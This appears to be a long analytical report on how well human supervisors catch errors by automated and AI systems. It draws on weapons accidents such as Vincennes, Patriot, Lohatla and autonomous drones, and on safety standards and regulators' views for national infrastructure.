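In the geofence calculation, the automatic monitor responded in 0.5 seconds and needed a margin of 65 metres to stop an aircraft flying at 20 m/s. If a remote pilot needs eight seconds to look up, work out what is happening and press the button, the aircraft covers 160 metres in that time and the margin grows to 215 metres. To keep the margin at 65 metres, the aircraft would have to slow to about 7 m/s. A veto is therefore useful against a badly chosen landing site, which the pilot can spot a minute before landing, but almost useless against a sudden swerve towards the road.

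### What has been tried to improve supervision

**Training.** The cadets' results are encouraging, but Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short course could make things worse by leading sceptics to trust AI too much. Experience helps but does not solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This is perhaps the most worrying result, because the radiologists were doing their normal work with the images in front of them.

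**Explanations.** In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced people's aversion to the AI, and Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information closed the gap with intelligence from humans. These results show that people used the AI more, which is an improvement only if the AI was reliable enough to justify it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out the assumptions of an AI agent working on a computer. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

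Experiments on uncrewed vehicles have had somewhat more encouraging results. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* cites earlier studies by the same team in which people used the automation's advice more accurately when they were shown more about its reasoning. The improvement was 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify advice independently, and that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

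However, verification has to test for the relevant faults. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 36 people overseeing an AI that wrote software. They felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault. Similarly, a pilot at the base who confirms that the battery is charged and the radio works has not checked whether anyone is behind the crate.

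**Displayed uncertainty.** The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Both advisers were wrong equally often, so relying more on the first could not reduce errors, though it would be sensible if the descriptions were accurate. Stating uncertainty case by case, such as "60% sure that the pad is clear", might work better, but the experiment did not test this.

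**Forced delays.** Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but its participants were planning healthy meals. The measures may not have the same benefit for an operator with ten seconds to identify an aircraft.

Of these measures, experiments support only the transparent displays for uncrewed vehicles and the measures in the meal-planning study as ways to improve how people use a machine's advice. The evidence on training comes from comparing groups that already differed.

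### How many errors get through

Suppose the landing software makes 1,000 recommendations, two years' work at the base, and 1% of them are wrong. If the remote pilot catches 60% of the errors, the sum is short:

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 errors

10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 errors that pass

This assumes that the pilot is equally likely to catch every error. But a scene that is hard for the software is often hard for the pilot too, just as two detectors often struggle with the same scene. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on avoiding ship collisions, made the automation err more often on difficult cases because real automation plausibly does so.

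Suppose testers measured the 60% by planting errors, half in easy scenes and half in hard ones. The pilot caught 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones. In service, nine of the software's ten errors occur in hard scenes. The pilot then catches an average of 3.6 errors (0.9 easy and 2.7 hard) and misses 6.4. The last column of the table uses the trial calculations' assumption that one unsafe landing in 20 kills a member of the public.

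| Supervision | Errors caught | Errors that pass | Public deaths, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | One in 4 years |
| Pilot catches 60% of errors of every kind | 6 | 4 | One in 10 years |
| Nine of the ten errors occur in hard scenes | 3.6 | 6.4 | One in 6 years |
| The same cues always mislead both | 0 | 10 | One in 4 years |

The pilot in the second and third rows is the same person with the same skill. A camera on a mast beside the pad might help more than a better pilot would, because it would give the pilot evidence that the software lacks.

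Supervisors also reject good recommendations. If the pilot overrules 1% of the 990 correct ones, that makes about ten needless cancellations, which at the base usually only waste time. If the crew of an air-defence battery rejects a correct warning, a missile could get through. Ten such rejections and four uncaught errors make 14 mistakes, more than the machine would have made alone. The sonar operators rejected far more than 1% of correct cues.

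The danger grows as machines become more capable than the people supervising them. Breaking Defense (2026) reported on a September 2025 US Air Force experiment in which AI tools outperformed American, Canadian and British personnel at a key part of planning operations. A person who is worse than the machine at the whole task can still be a useful check, but only if they notice things the machine misses.

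More reliable software may also make its supervisor less watchful, as Lyell and Coiera's review suggests. This complacency can cancel a modest improvement in the software but not a large one. If the software's error rate halves from ten to five in 1,000 and the pilot's catch rate drops from 60% to 20%, four errors still pass, the same number as before. If the error rate falls to one in 1,000, at most one error passes, even if the pilot catches none.

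The base could not measure the catch rate accurately by waiting for real errors. Two years of service would produce about ten, and catching six of them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%. Testers would have to plant errors in a simulator, including enough hard ones to resemble the software's real errors.

### From the laboratory to the control room

Experiments plant errors much more often than systems in service should make them. The radiologists received wrong suggestions in 12 of their last 40 cases, and Holbrook's robot disagreed half the time. People who meet an error every few minutes have a reason to stay alert, so these studies may overstate how often people would catch errors from software that is wrong once in 100 landings.

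Real stakes could have the opposite effect. A commander whose decision could kill people may take more care than a cadet identifying aircraft in a twelve-minute survey, or may be too frightened and tired to think. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military threat detection. Smith's sonar study comes closest to a working control room, with trained personnel, realistic equipment and long sessions, but volunteers who know that researchers are watching may still behave unusually well.

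Experiments also provide little evidence about habits that develop over months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool and then drifted back towards their old practice. A test in the first week would have misrepresented the tool's effect. Supervisors of an autonomous aircraft could also drift, perhaps towards approving everything.

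Most of the experiments test one person alone, but real supervisors follow orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors are the organisation's fault. Testing operators individually would miss this organisational cause. A duty holder could learn more by testing the whole team in a realistic shift, including a commander who presses for the deliveries to be on time.

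### What a supervisor can still add

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. They also argue that leaving everything to the AI may be a mistake where people have contextual information that it lacks. For example, the remote pilot might know from a phone call that a school group is visiting the base, which no camera over the pad would show in time.

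People can also decline to do what the rules allow. Shereshevsky notes that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons. A human-led process might identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI might produce 50 a day. An officer who spends ten minutes on each would need about 17 hours a year for the first list and more than eight hours a day for the second. Restraint then depends on giving the officer enough time or capping the number of targets. Shereshevsky's argument is theoretical, but Holbrook's civilian participants showed some restraint, in that they were less willing to reverse a judgement that a target was civilian than one that it was hostile.

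Accountability is the hardest benefit to test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for meaningful control. The system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. Supervision meets neither condition if a remote pilot has two seconds to assess each landing and is reprimanded for each cancelled delivery. That pilot would mainly be someone to blame. The base could give the pilot a side view of the pad, a minute to decide and a written right to cancel without explanation. It could also make the duty holder accountable for the pilot's workload, because the pilot cannot reduce it.

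## Accidents and combat use

Automated weapons have killed people by mistake since at least the 1980s, usually under human supervision. The older cases involve automated rather than autonomous systems, but they are useful evidence because inquiries examined how crews, software and organisations failed together. Accounts of recent drones are much less detailed.

| Case | Deaths | The machine's part | People's part |
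|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | About 290 | Tracked the airliner correctly | Misidentified it and fired |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | 2 | Classified the jet as a missile | Accepted the classification and fired |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Reported a missile and, by one account, launched automatically | Readied the launchers |
| Lohatla gun, 2007 | 9 | Swung round and fired after a part broke | Had just repaired the gun |
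| Drones near Bakhmut, 2024 | At least 2 | Reportedly picked the targets | Chose the area |
| Drone in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | 3 | Reportedly picked the object to attack | Chose the area and type of target |

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised system that combines radar, displays and missile control. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Aegis recorded the airliner correctly throughout its seven-minute flight, as it climbed inside a civil air corridor and sent a civil identification code. The crew nevertheless told their captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

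The first mistake involved equipment that sends a radio signal to an aircraft and reads the code in the reply. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. The equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, and for almost 90 seconds it kept reading replies from the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground probably replied with a code that the crew associated with F-14s.

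The second mistake came in the last minute, when a sailor called out that the aircraft was descending although the console showed it climbing. The large screens in front of the captain could not display altitude. Navy medical staff who advised the inquiry thought the sailor, already convinced that an attack was coming, might have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and had less than four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

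The inquiry found no negligence by the crew and said that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards a gun battle. Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about the importance of the altitude report. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought it might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that unlikely. Iran accused the United States of shooting the airliner down deliberately, but the inquiry rejected this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

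Two other disputed points come from weaker sources. The Iran Chamber Society says that the crew of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* attributes the altitude error to a reused track number, which led the captain to ask about a different aircraft that was descending. The inquiry had found no mix-up of track numbers on the data link between ships.

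Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. This gives limited support to automation. Crowe noted that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. A fully automatic ship would have needed a rule for unknown aircraft that approach and ignore warnings, and under a strict rule it would have killed the same passengers.

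A hazard analysis could have caught the identification fault by examining what the equipment would show once the selected aircraft had moved on. Trials with airliners in the area could have shown how crews coped without altitude on the main screens. Fogarty recommended fixes for both problems and suggested that some target drones in live exercises should fly like airliners. However, *Sources Admit Humans to Blame in Iranair Downing* in the Los Angeles Times reports one official as saying that nobody could replicate combat stress in training.

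This kind of mistake has continued on warships. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the US Navy's own F/A-18s. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown and a related near miss to many problems, some of them systemic.

### Patriot and the Tornado, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the radar picture is more cluttered and ambiguous.

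In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery's radar display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight groups of contributory factors.

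The first problem was that Patriot's rules for classifying missiles were very broad, because its designers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide. The software recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including a failure to answer an identification signal. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

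Identification failed on both the Tornado and the battery. Coalition aircraft in Iraq identified themselves with an encrypted code called Mode 4 and a simpler one called Mode 1. The Tornado's equipment had passed a ground check of Mode 4, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could check for Mode 4 but not Mode 1, because the Mode 1 codes had not been loaded.

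The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew were working alone, not that the software had unusual freedom.

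The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little training on false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had followed their rules of engagement, which the inquiry also judged too weak.

The American account is narrower. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two findings are compatible but suggest different remedies. Someone relying only on the American finding might repair the transponder and leave the classification rules unchanged.

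### Patriot and the F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to add a second check before firing. Batteries stayed in automatic mode with their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. According to Hawley, radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a missile and found White's aircraft instead.

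The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account, which differs from Hawley's. In this account, two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, their agreement made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. The accounts differ on whether the jet itself or interference was mistaken for a missile, and on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, while Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

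Whichever version is right, agreement between two batteries with the same kind of radar and software was weak confirmation.

### Why so many alarms were false

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, against about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had recognised every real missile and misclassified only 1 friendly flight in 10,000, it would still have misclassified about four friendly flights over the same period.

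False missiles: 41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1

Share of alarms that are false: 4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) = 31%

Nearly a third of the alarms would then be friendly aircraft, even though the software correctly identified 99.99% of friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the share would have been less than 0.5%, and trusting the system would have been sensible. The Board likewise said that the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor fit for this war.

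According to Hawley, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. That is 18% of engagements, but only about 1 in 20,500 coalition flights. A tester who looked only at the rate per flight might have thought the system very safe.

### What could have revealed the Patriot problems

Testers would have needed about 61,000 friendly flights to have a 95% chance of seeing one such shootdown in ordinary flying. They could have found most of the causes much faster by looking for them. The left column of the table summarises causes from the inquiries and Hawley's account, and the right column lists what, with hindsight, might have exposed each one.

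| Cause | Evidence that could have revealed it |
|---|---|
| Broad classification rules | A staged flight in which a friendly jet descends towards a battery with its transponder off |
| A transponder that failed without warning | A failure-mode analysis of its power supply and cockpit warning |
| Missing codes and data links | A trial using only the equipment that the battery would have on arrival |
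| Crews who trusted every alarm | Simulator sessions with planted false missiles |
| Return routes that ignored the batteries | A hazard analysis covering the aircraft and batteries together |
| "Ready" meaning "fire" in automatic mode | An STPA analysis of the order to ready the launchers |

Some of this evidence already existed. The Defense Science Board says Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and that the Board remained "puzzled" why nobody had properly fixed it. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War and similar incidents in later tests. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army against relying on automatic mode. An investigator later said the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

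Hawley is describing his own forecast, and nobody has counted the warnings about other weapons that did not come true. Even so, the exercises and tests are strong evidence that the Army could have known of the risk. As with the Nimrod, apparent success had made people complacent. After the 1991 war, the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews.

### Fixes and their price

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force withdrew the batteries' permission to fire on their own authority, even in self-defence. This prevented another mistaken launch but left little time to stop a ballistic missile, and Hawley thinks it effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one. Patriot had successfully engaged eight of the nine earlier missiles, and probably the ninth, and none of the nine caused coalition deaths.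 A fair account of Patriot's risk to life would weigh those interceptions against the three deaths, but nobody can say how many people the missiles would have killed.

Other fixes were more specific. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and an identification check with a controller after every take-off. The Defense Science Board wanted aircraft to have safe return corridors and Patriot operators to have more control. The Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications.

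The improvement was still incomplete in 2017. Hawley reports that training was not much longer, that the Army still moved operators on before they became proficient, and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software. These incidents were most common when the test departed from its script.

### The gun at Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007 a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 at the Lohatla training centre. Eight guns stood in a line 20 metres apart, facing north, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). Technicians had just repaired one of them. When it fired, it swung 90 degrees to the left, along the line.

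A board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The army inspected its 48 guns and found sheared pins in ten of them.

*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the official findings ruled out faulty software, despite speculation after the accident that it was to blame. They also ruled out negligence, but Richard Young, a defence technology executive, disputed this finding. He believed that the gun's end-stops, which should have kept it from turning outside a set arc, were not in place.

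If the board was right, the Lohatla accident is evidence about the risks of conventional machinery. A failure-mode analysis could have covered what the gun would do if the pin sheared, and a routine inspection could have found the worn pins. If Young was right, the crew also lacked a simple engineered limit that would have worked whatever the cause. The board recommended redesigning the guns and retesting them before the army accepted them back.

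The basic facts took time to establish. The day after the accident, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) reported in *9 killed in army horror* that the gun had fired hundreds of shells. The defence minister later told parliament that the burst lasted an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht writes that the gun fired eight shells in two seconds.

### US Navy boats, 2025

Newer systems have had accidents in testing. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an uncrewed boat stalled during a US Navy test off California and another hit it and ran over its deck. Weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Nobody died in either accident. A person familiar with the events blamed software failures and human error.

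Tests are meant to find such faults, so the accidents are partly a sign that testing works, but they also show that a trial can endanger the people who run it. The captain would have been safer with a physical switch that disconnected the uncrewed boat's engine during towing, whatever its software commanded.

### Drones that choose their own targets

The first known deaths from fully autonomous drones may have occurred in 2024, though they were not reported until June 2026. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Ukrainian test in which ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two Russian soldiers. The drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

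This was combat use, and the deaths were intended. If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the drones would also have attacked a farmer or a surrendering soldier in the field, so the safety of such people depended on whoever chose the area. Before a wider deployment, a duty holder would want trials with dummies representing civilians, medics and surrendering soldiers, because the deaths of two soldiers do not show how the drones would respond to them.

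In July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing three Ukrainian civilians, including a 19-year-old student. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), drawing on reporting by The New York Times, says the drone carried a commercial Nvidia chip and had no parts for remote piloting. People had programmed it to fly to the area, and its software reportedly picked the object to attack. These findings come from Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage.

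Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that people had told the drone to destroy propane tanks, and that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. If so, the deaths may have had little to do with target recognition, since the drone could have identified a tank correctly and then flown badly. Trials of obstacle avoidance might have revealed that weakness, which a test of target recognition would have missed.

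Better assurance might not have saved anyone either. An attack on propane tanks at a petrol station is likely to kill civilians even if the drone flies perfectly. The people who chose that type of target created most of the risk before launch, and a remotely piloted drone sent to attack the same type of target could have killed the same three people.

### The school in Minab and AI advice

In a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia, onboard software picks the target during the attack. Military planners can also use AI much earlier, to sort intelligence and suggest targets. A person may then approve a target and fire an ordinary missile at fixed coordinates, but the attack could still go wrong because of what the AI suggested.

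The debate about this second use includes the deadly 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The strike happened during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, and led to scrutiny of the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. Oliverio links it to the warnings that Congress heard in September about relying on human approval. It has not been established whether AI suggested the school as a target, ranked it, failed to flag it as a school, or had any part in the strike at all.

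The ruins of the school would look the same under several explanations. An analyst might have used an old map, with no AI involved. A program might have used the same map and put the building on a list, which an officer approved in seconds. Or the program might have correctly identified the building as a school, and somebody overruled it. AI would have contributed to the error in the second case, but in the third it would have been a safeguard that people ignored.

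To tell these apart, investigators would need a record of who or what first proposed the target, how old the data was, and how long the approving officer had to decide. Even a flawless safety case for the missile would not cover errors in choosing targets. Before such a tool is fielded, testers could give it a list that includes buildings whose use has changed, then count how many errors get past both the software and the officer.

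### What the accident record leaves out

Of these cases, only Patriot has a published count of the friendly aircraft it did not shoot down. Even so, two shootdowns in 41,000 flights are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700, and that range applies only to that war, equipment and crews. Nobody outside the armed forces knows how many times autonomous drones have been used. One known accident with a drone of the Zaporizhzhia type would be a rate of 1 in 20 if Russia had launched 20 of them by July 2026, or 1 in 20,000 if it had launched 20,000 and no other accident went unnoticed.

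Accidents probably go unnoticed. Investigators could examine the drone in Zaporizhzhia because it fell where Ukraine could collect it. A drone that loses its radio link and explodes behind enemy lines may leave no picture of what it attacked. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can then verify what the drone detected, even after the strike.

Wreckage also has limits as evidence. The absence of a radio receiver can show that nobody was steering the drone, and a powerful chip shows that software could have picked the target. Investigators would probably need the program or the drone's stored data to establish that it did. Each side in a war has reasons to exaggerate or deny what the other's weapons do, and manufacturers may want their products to sound more capable than they are.

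Recorded data can show that sincere testimony is wrong. After the Vincennes shootdown, several crew members remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet when the missiles were launched or struck. The ship's tapes show that it was above 12,000 feet and climbing. In at least one case, the remembered altitude matched that of the falling wreck 33 seconds after it was hit. Without the tapes, the inquiry might well have accepted that the aircraft was diving.

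Much of the remaining evidence is secret. The Defense Science Board published a summary of its report on Patriot, but the full report is classified. The public version of the Vincennes inquiry omits most of the rules of engagement. In South Africa, Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* shows an opposition politician still demanding the findings after the government had confirmed that the report was complete.

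Records of near misses are the most useful missing evidence, because near misses happen more often than deaths. A report reprinted by the AI Incident Database quotes a journalist who was in a Patriot command post in 2003 when a technician from the manufacturer ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Operators were seeing missiles that did not exist, and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. White had heard enough about Patriots to name them as one of his main worries in his last email home (UPI, 2003). If nobody fires, an incident may not be recorded in an accident database, even though it could have warned the next crew.

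## Evidence from national infrastructure

Civil operators can publish more about their accidents than armed forces can, and some of their driverless machines have run for decades. These operators work in sectors such as energy, transport and water, whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy. Their experience could fill some gaps in the military evidence, but only where the dangers and conditions are similar enough.

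### Direct and indirect deaths

A machine can kill someone directly, for example when an inspection robot's arm hits a technician or a driverless lorry runs over a surveyor. The victim is beside the machine, and investigators know within hours where to look. Nearly all the cargo aircraft's dangers are of this kind.

Infrastructure can also kill indirectly, when a service that people depend on stops. Suppose a learned controller manages part of a city's electricity supply. On a hot afternoon, a single wrong command leads to two deaths:

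1. A faulty sensor reports that a transformer is overheating, and the controller disconnects it.
2. The transformer's load shifts to a neighbouring line, which overheats.
3. That line's protection disconnects it, exactly as designed, and the city loses power for eight hours.
4. Of the 200 people who use breathing machines at home, 20 have batteries that run out before the power returns.
5. Ambulances reach 18 of them in time, and two die.

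If the controller wrongly disconnects the transformer twice a year, and the neighbouring line is busy enough to fail in 1 of 20 such cases, the average is easy to work out:

2 × 1/20 = 0.1 blackouts a year

0.1 × 2 = 0.2 deaths a year

A helicopter crash that killed two crew members every ten years would have the same average, 0.2 deaths a year. The cheapest remedy may not involve the controller. Better batteries for 20 people might cost £10,000, but a team that examined only the software would miss that option.

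Indirect deaths are hard to count, because a death certificate will list lung disease but not the power controller failure that contributed to it. In *Lights Out* (2012), Anderson and Bell compared deaths in New York City during the August 2003 blackout with deaths on ordinary days, and estimated about 90 extra deaths, mostly from disease. The blackout, which affected the north-eastern United States and Canada, did not involve learned software, but a conventional software fault had silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room and helped the blackout spread.

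An AI tool can start a dangerous chain of events without controlling any equipment. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, gives the example of a program that recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which can shut down the reactor and put extra demands on its protection system. If that system failed once in every 10,000 demands, an increase from one shutdown a year to four would raise its failure rate from once in 10,000 years to once in 2,500.

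Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe electricity and communications as hubs from which failures spread to other sectors. They add that people cannot balance a power grid within milliseconds, so full automation may be the right choice there. Their paper is conceptual and contains no accident counts, but their point about speed means that a fair assessment of the city's controller would also count the blackouts it prevents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who study how people might lose control of AI systems, recommend looking for cascading failures before deploying AI in national infrastructure or the military.

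### How the setting differs from defence

A waterworks stays in one place, so engineers can record its pressures and flows for years before a learned controller operates a valve, whereas a cargo aircraft could move to a base in another climate within a month. The waterworks also produces far more data, because its pumps run all day. However, most of that data describes normal running, and twenty years of it may include only one serious flood.

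Nuclear operators answer to an outside regulator, whereas the Military Aviation Authority is part of the ministry whose aircraft it regulates. British nuclear operators, like defence dutyholders, must reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but "dutyholder" usually means the licensed company in the nuclear industry and a named officer in defence.

National infrastructure is not built to hurt people, so its operators never have to separate intended deaths from unintended ones. They also can't cite a military benefit to justify a high risk, only ordinary benefits such as cheaper water, fewer blackouts or less radiation for workers.

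### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets for "safety functions", such as cutting off a boiler's fuel when the pressure gets too high. The targets are divided into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs). If a function has to act no more than once a year, the target limits its probability of failing when needed. If it has to act more often or continuously, the target limits its rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table also gives the amount of failure-free testing needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a function meets the less strict end of each band.

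| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Clean demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 29 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 299 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2,995 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 3,420 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 29,956 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 34,200 years |

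The targets apply to the whole function, from the pressure sensor to the fuel valve. Engineers calculate them mainly from random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. They do not normally calculate a failure rate for the software. Instead, the standard prescribes methods for writing and checking the software, and these become stricter at higher levels.

A learned component rarely meets a safety integrity level (SIL) by itself, because the prescribed methods are hard to apply to it and its failure rate is hard to establish. The methods assume that someone has specified what the software should do and that others can check the code against that specification. According to the three nuclear regulators, nobody yet has a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail.

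The regulators' statement is too sweeping for simple cases. If a fixed image classifier finds all 299 cracks in a fair sample, testers can say that it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100 cracks of that kind. But they can't apply that figure to a different kind of crack, a new camera or a retrained classifier. The statement is much closer to the truth for a controller that has to handle any condition that arises in a power station.

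### Keeping the learned component out of the protection system

Engineers usually let the learned component run the process while separate, simpler equipment protects people. At a heating plant, a neural network could adjust the boiler to save fuel, and an independent pressure switch would cut off the fuel at a fixed limit, whatever the network commanded. The switch could meet safety integrity level (SIL) 2 even if nobody could assign a SIL to the network.

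As with an aircraft's runtime monitor, the protection the switch gives depends on how often it has to act. If a retrained network let the pressure rise too far every month, the switch would have to meet the stricter hourly targets that IEC 61508 sets for protection needed more than once a year. Operators therefore need to record how often the switch acts, as well as whether it works.

The switch also needs its own pressure sensor, and separation works only where a simple measurement shows when conditions become dangerous. A boiler has a safe pressure, but the cargo aircraft has no equally simple sensor to detect that a child is about to climb the fence.

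### What nuclear regulators accept

The three regulators' paper sets out what they are likely to ask, though it is not formal guidance. It classifies AI systems by how much they do without people and how serious a failure would be. If an AI helps engineers design a safety system, someone can check its output before using it. If an AI adjusts a reactor's protection in real time, there may be no time to check, so more robust equipment must be able to contain its mistakes.

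The regulators expect some high-consequence uses to be very hard to justify. They think most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. They favour the simplest technology that will do the job, and conventional equipment that restricts the AI's inputs and outputs.

They do accept that AI can make work safer. One of their examples is a machine that replaces workers who handle radioactive material in a sealed "glove box". The risk that the machine damages the box may be negligible compared with the radiation it spares the workers. The case for replacing the helicopter at the base is similar, except that the new aircraft might spare the crew but endanger drivers.

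Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has approached AI cautiously. In April 2024, ONR reported that nobody had used AI to deliver critical safety or security functions in the civil nuclear sector. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) described a seven-month project in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through two possible uses of AI. Both involved neural networks or similar software that would perform a single task and stop learning before entering service.

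In the first case, software would examine X-ray-type images of welds and clear the sound ones. A radiographer would review every serious defect the software reported, but only a sample of the cleared images. The target was the current industry standard of detecting 90% of serious defects with 95% confidence. A team could meet it by finding 29 defects out of 29.

If the software missed 1 defect in 10, it would be at the very bottom of safety integrity level (SIL) 1, so the plant's safety would have to come mostly from other checks. Suppose 20 welds in 1,000 have serious defects and the software misses two. If the radiographer rechecks one in ten of the images the software cleared, there is an 81% chance that both defects will go undetected.

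The other use was sorting nuclear waste, which workers and radiation detectors currently do without sending anything to the wrong place. The software identifies about 80% of the relevant items, and a conventional gamma-ray detector would then check those. This check would catch false alarms, but to catch the other 20% or so of relevant items, the detector would also have to scan everything the software rejected.

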